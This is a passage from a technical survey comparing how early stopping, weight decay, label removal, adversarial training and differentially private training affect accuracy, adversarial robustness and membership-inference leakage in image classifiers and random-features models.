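| CIFAR-100 | 96.8% → 79.8% | 69.3% → 68.2% | 15.8% → 3.1% |
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 99.7% → 96.7% | 94.9% → 93.2% | 4.5% → 0.8% |

These figures reflect all the changes combined, so they do not isolate the effect of weight decay. On CIFAR-10, the regularized network still fitted all but 1.2% of its training labels, so unfitted labels can explain only part of the improvement. Its confidence changed much more than its fit to the labels. Average loss on test images was 71 times the loss on training images for the baseline, but only 1.9 times for the regularized network.

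The attack still found 27 times as many CIFAR-10 members as guessing would. But an outsider would have trouble relying on its results, because he would have to choose a threshold without knowing any of the target's training data. Jebreel and colleagues set a very strict threshold using only shadow models and assumed that one candidate in 100 was a member. On average, about two-thirds of the records that the attack flagged for the regularized CIFAR-10 networks were members, though this share varied widely between networks.

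Weak attacks can make a defence look better than it is. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) retested existing defences with improved attacks and found them less effective than earlier work had reported. Jebreel and colleagues used one of the strongest known attacks, so this is less of a concern for their results, but they did not measure adversarial risk.

### Removing suspect labels

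Removing an example keeps the model from training on its label at all, which helps if the label is wrong and enough similar examples remain to replace it. In the running example, with 10,000 training points and η = 0.1, suppose we drop every point whose label differs from the majority label among its five nearest neighbours. This removes about 991 of the 1,000 wrong labels and only about 77 of the 9,000 right ones.

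The nearest-neighbour rule trained on the remaining points misclassifies about 0.1% of new inputs instead of 10%. If an adversary can reach 20 training points, the chance that at least one is mislabelled falls from 88% to about 2%. The advantage of the simplest membership test falls from 0.18 to nearly zero, because the rule no longer reproduces the wrong labels and would predict most of the right ones even for points it was not trained on.

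This works because every point in the example has many neighbours of the same class. A rare training point may have none, so a vote would often discard its label even when the label is correct. This is consistent with the loss of ordinary accuracy that Lee and colleagues saw after removing the hardest CIFAR-10 images.

Removing records may also shift the privacy risk to other people. *The Privacy Onion Effect* reports that removing the most exposed records from a training set makes some previously safe records vulnerable to the same attack. Correcting every wrong label would still leave much of the leakage, at least on CIFAR-100. The best attack Chen and colleagues tested on that dataset was right 82% of the time even with the original labels.

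### Adversarial training

Adversarial training can leave labels unfitted because it requires the network to predict each label throughout a small region around its input. This makes a wrong label harder to fit, especially when correctly labelled inputs are nearby.

Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images, or about 9,000. About 8,100 of these labels were wrong, since one in ten would be right by chance. An ordinary network fitted every label in the training set. An adversarially trained network fitted all but 997 labels, 994 of which were random. It therefore fitted almost all of the untouched labels, but also about seven in eight of the wrong ones.

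The attack in this experiment could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Strokes rarely line up between two images of the same digit, so the images usually differ by more than 0.6 at some pixel. When they do, no altered image is within the attack's reach from both. A flexible enough network can therefore robustly fit a right label on one image and a wrong label on the other, which may be why the network still fit so many wrong labels.

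On CIFAR-10, Sanyal and colleagues measured accuracy on unaltered images for networks trained against attacks of different sizes. The radius is a Euclidean distance.

| Attack radius in training | Test accuracy | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.25% | 99.98% |
| 0.25 | 92.77% | 97.23% |
| 1.0 | 81.62% | 86.03% |

They attribute part of this loss to rare examples. The training images that only the adversarially trained network got wrong had higher memorization scores than average for their class. Some closely resembled test images that this network also got wrong, while an ordinary network classified both the training and test images correctly. Because adversarial training cannot distinguish a rare image of a dog from an image of a cat labelled as a dog, it sometimes fits neither image.

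#### Robustness lost late in training

As adversarial training runs longer, the model fits more of the training labels and the benefit shrinks. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that test error under attack reaches a minimum and then rises, even as training error under attack keeps falling. Researchers call this robust overfitting. The table gives test error under attacks that can change each pixel by a limited amount.

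| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Rice and colleagues compared several remedies for the loss of robustness late in training, using CIFAR-10 and a smaller network. Early stopping, guided by 1,000 held-out images, gave an error under attack of 46.9%. Training to the end gave 55.2% with weight decay, 48.8% with part of each image masked, and 49.1% with pairs of images blended. The only method that clearly improved on early stopping alone combined it with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, and its error was 40.2%. Larger networks had lower errors under attack, but they also lost robustness late in training.

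Label noise is one proposed explanation, even for datasets with few wrong labels. Adversarial training keeps an altered image's original label, so it may create noise of its own when the alteration makes the image look like another class. This would fit the finding in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) that the loss is much milder on CIFAR-10 when the attack can change each pixel by at most 2/255.

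*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) offers more direct evidence, tracing the loss of robustness to training images that the network can fit only by memorizing them. When the labels of these images were shuffled, the network still reached nearly 100% training accuracy on them under attack, and its test accuracy under attack declined about as it did with the correct labels. Lee and colleagues saw much the same with random labels on hard images. Fitting such images seems to do the same damage as fitting noise, even when their labels are correct.

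Newer training methods reduce robust overfitting but haven't eliminated it. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) notes that it also affects a broader form of adversarial training, which guards against shifts in the whole data distribution. The paper proposes a version that also accounts for the error of learning from a finite sample. In 2026, More and colleagues described the gap between training and test error under attack as a persistent challenge.

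### More robust networks that leak more

Adversarial training can make a model less fragile but leak more about its training data, even if fitting individual examples causes both problems. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 47%. It also raised the accuracy of membership inference from 57.4% to 75.7%, which increased the membership advantage from 0.15 to 0.51.

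The adversarially trained network still fitted 99.99% of its training labels on unaltered images, so it had effectively not stopped short of an exact fit. It had also learned to keep its predictions constant around each training image, which gave each image more influence on the network. Song and colleagues tested this by removing 60 training images, ten at a time, and retraining. The network's confidence in the removed images changed more with adversarial training than with ordinary training.

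The network's predictions were less constant on new images than on training images. Under attack, it classified 96.1% of training images correctly but only 46.6% of test images. An attacker who alters a record and flags it as a member if the network still predicts its label would have an advantage of about 0.49. The gap in accuracy under attack can therefore account for nearly all of the measured leakage.

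Leakage also grew with the amount of adversarial training. Song and colleagues inferred membership from the network's confidence in unaltered images, and were right 57.4% of the time when none of the training images had been altered, 67.2% when half had, 71.1% when three-quarters had and 74.9% when all had. Training against larger changes had a similar effect. Their attack using altered images was right 66.5% of the time when the training limit was 2/255 per pixel, 72.4% at 4/255 and 75.7% at 8/255.

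Robust networks that fitted their training data poorly leaked much less information about it. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, a network trained for provable robustness reached only 75.1% training accuracy and 74.3% test accuracy. Membership inference attacks on it were right at most 50.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. However, Song and colleagues' attack used a single confidence threshold for all images, and such attacks can miss serious leaks of individual records.

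Adversarial robustness and privacy both improved when training included a penalty that encouraged the network to treat altered and unaltered images alike. The table compares adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST with and without this penalty.

| Measurement | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 99.9% | 89.0% |
| Test accuracy | 90.9% | 87.0% |
| Test accuracy under attack | 68.1% | 78.7% |
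| Accuracy of membership inference | 64.5% | 51.5% |

The penalty left 11% of the training labels unfitted and lowered test accuracy by about four points. On a small collection of face photographs, it also improved robustness and reduced leakage, but the network still fitted 99.3% of its labels and leaked more than an ordinary network.

The CIFAR-10 results of Sanyal and colleagues also suggest that the conflict depends on how closely the network fits its training data. The gap between training and test accuracy in their networks was 4.7 percentage points with ordinary training and 4.4 points with adversarial training at the largest radius, so adversarial training gave the simplest membership test no extra advantage. In Song and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, adversarial training widened the gap from 5.0 to 12.7 points. But Sanyal and colleagues did not run a membership attack, and one that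 altered the images might have found more leakage.

Robust overfitting may explain part of the leakage that Song and colleagues measured. Their CIFAR-10 network had probably trained well past its most robust point. Its test error under attack was 53.4%, much closer to the 51.4% that Rice and colleagues saw at the end of training than to the lowest error they saw, 43.2%. Stopping earlier should have made the network more robust and reduced the leakage, but Song and colleagues did not test this.

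Earlier work left open whether robustness and privacy must conflict, and *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) asked the same question soon afterwards. The most informative test would be to repeat the comparison with early stopping and a likelihood-ratio attack, but no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this.

### Differentially private training

An algorithm that always interpolates cannot give meaningful differential privacy, so private training has to leave something unfitted. The usual method, differentially private gradient descent, does so as follows:

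1. Compute the gradient of the loss for each training example separately.
2. Shorten any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no example can have a large effect.
3. Average the gradients, add random noise of the same size to every parameter, and update the model.
4. Stop after a planned number of steps, because a longer run needs more noise in each step for the same ε.

At ε = 1 and negligible δ, differential privacy limits the membership advantage of any attack to about 0.46. It usually lowers accuracy, and many researchers expected the loss in accuracy to grow with the number of parameters p, because the norm of the added noise grows as √p.

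Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime*, proved that this need not happen. They studied random-features models, which train only their p output coefficients. They compared the private model with the exact fit that ordinary gradient descent finds. With high probability, the standard risks of the two models differ by at most the order of

d/(nε) + √(d/n) + √(n/d^(3/2)),

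up to logarithmic factors. The difference vanishes when n is much larger than d but much smaller than d^(3/2), even if ε slowly shrinks to zero. The theorem requires p to be at least of order n², with no upper limit.

Privacy hurts performance so little here because the data contain more examples than the task needs. About d examples are enough to learn the linear part of the task, and the exact fit then hardly improves until n approaches d^(3/2). The surplus makes each individual example less important. By the time private training stops, it has nearly converged along the d strongest directions of the features and has barely begun along the others. When n is much larger than d, most of the label noise lies along those other directions, so the private model leaves most of it unfitted.

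Extra parameters do no harm because a larger model needs less training. The limit on gradient length must grow as √p, which increases the noise, but the required training time shrinks as d/p. These effects cancel, so the noise adds an error variance of order d²/(nε)² to each prediction, regardless of p.

The theorem guarantees little for datasets of ordinary size. For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000, d = 3,072 and ε = 1, the three terms add up to about 0.85 even without constants and logarithms, compared with a risk of 1 for always predicting zero when the labels are −1 and 1. The condition on p would also require billions of parameters, though Bombari and Mondelli expect the result to hold whenever p is much larger than n.

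Their experiments are more encouraging. With 2,000 examples in 100 dimensions and ε = 4, the private model's test loss fell as p grew and levelled off close to the non-private model's. For a two-layer network trained on MNIST with ε = 1, accuracy rose until the network had about 100,000 parameters and then stayed level up to about 10 million.

Bombari and Mondelli do not study adversarial risk. In the kind of model they use, fitting noisy labels exactly makes predictions sensitive to small input changes, no matter how many neurons the model has. Not fitting the label noise might therefore reduce this sensitivity, but the noise that private training adds could create a new weakness.

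In the worked linear example, suppose we add independent noise of the same size to all 100,001 coefficients. If this noise raises the standard risk by 0.001, it raises the attack term by about 2.3, nearly as much as fitting the label noise exactly does. The added noise barely changes predictions on ordinary inputs, because they vary little along most directions, but an adversary can shift an input in the direction of the whole noise vector. *Differentially Private Random Feature Model* (Liao, Needell and colleagues, 2024) obtains privacy by computing the minimum-norm exact fit and then adding noise. In the linear example, this approach would keep the fragility of the exact fit and make it worse.

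### The methods compared

In the table, "no direct test" means that none of the studies described here measured that outcome.

| Method | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Adversarial risk | Membership leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | little or no loss if training stops near its best point | falls; with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, error under attack is 43% instead of 51% | falls, but protection may require stopping before accuracy peaks |
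| Ridge regularization (worked linear example) | excess risk rises from 0.001 to 0.008 | attack term falls from 2.75 to 0.23 | advantage falls from 1 to about 0.7 |
| Weight decay with dropout and, for images, altered copies | changes by between +0.5 and −1.7 points | no direct test with ordinary training | share of members found falls by a factor of four to five |
| Removing suspect examples | falls by 2.5 points without the hardest CIFAR-10 images | accuracy under attack rises by 1.6 points with adversarial training | no direct test for wrong labels |
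| Adversarial training (CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel) | falls from 95% to 87% | accuracy under attack rises from 0% to 47% | advantage rises from 0.15 to 0.51 |
| Differentially private training | loss vanishes in the limit for large random-features models | no direct test | advantage is at most about 0.46 at ε = 1 |
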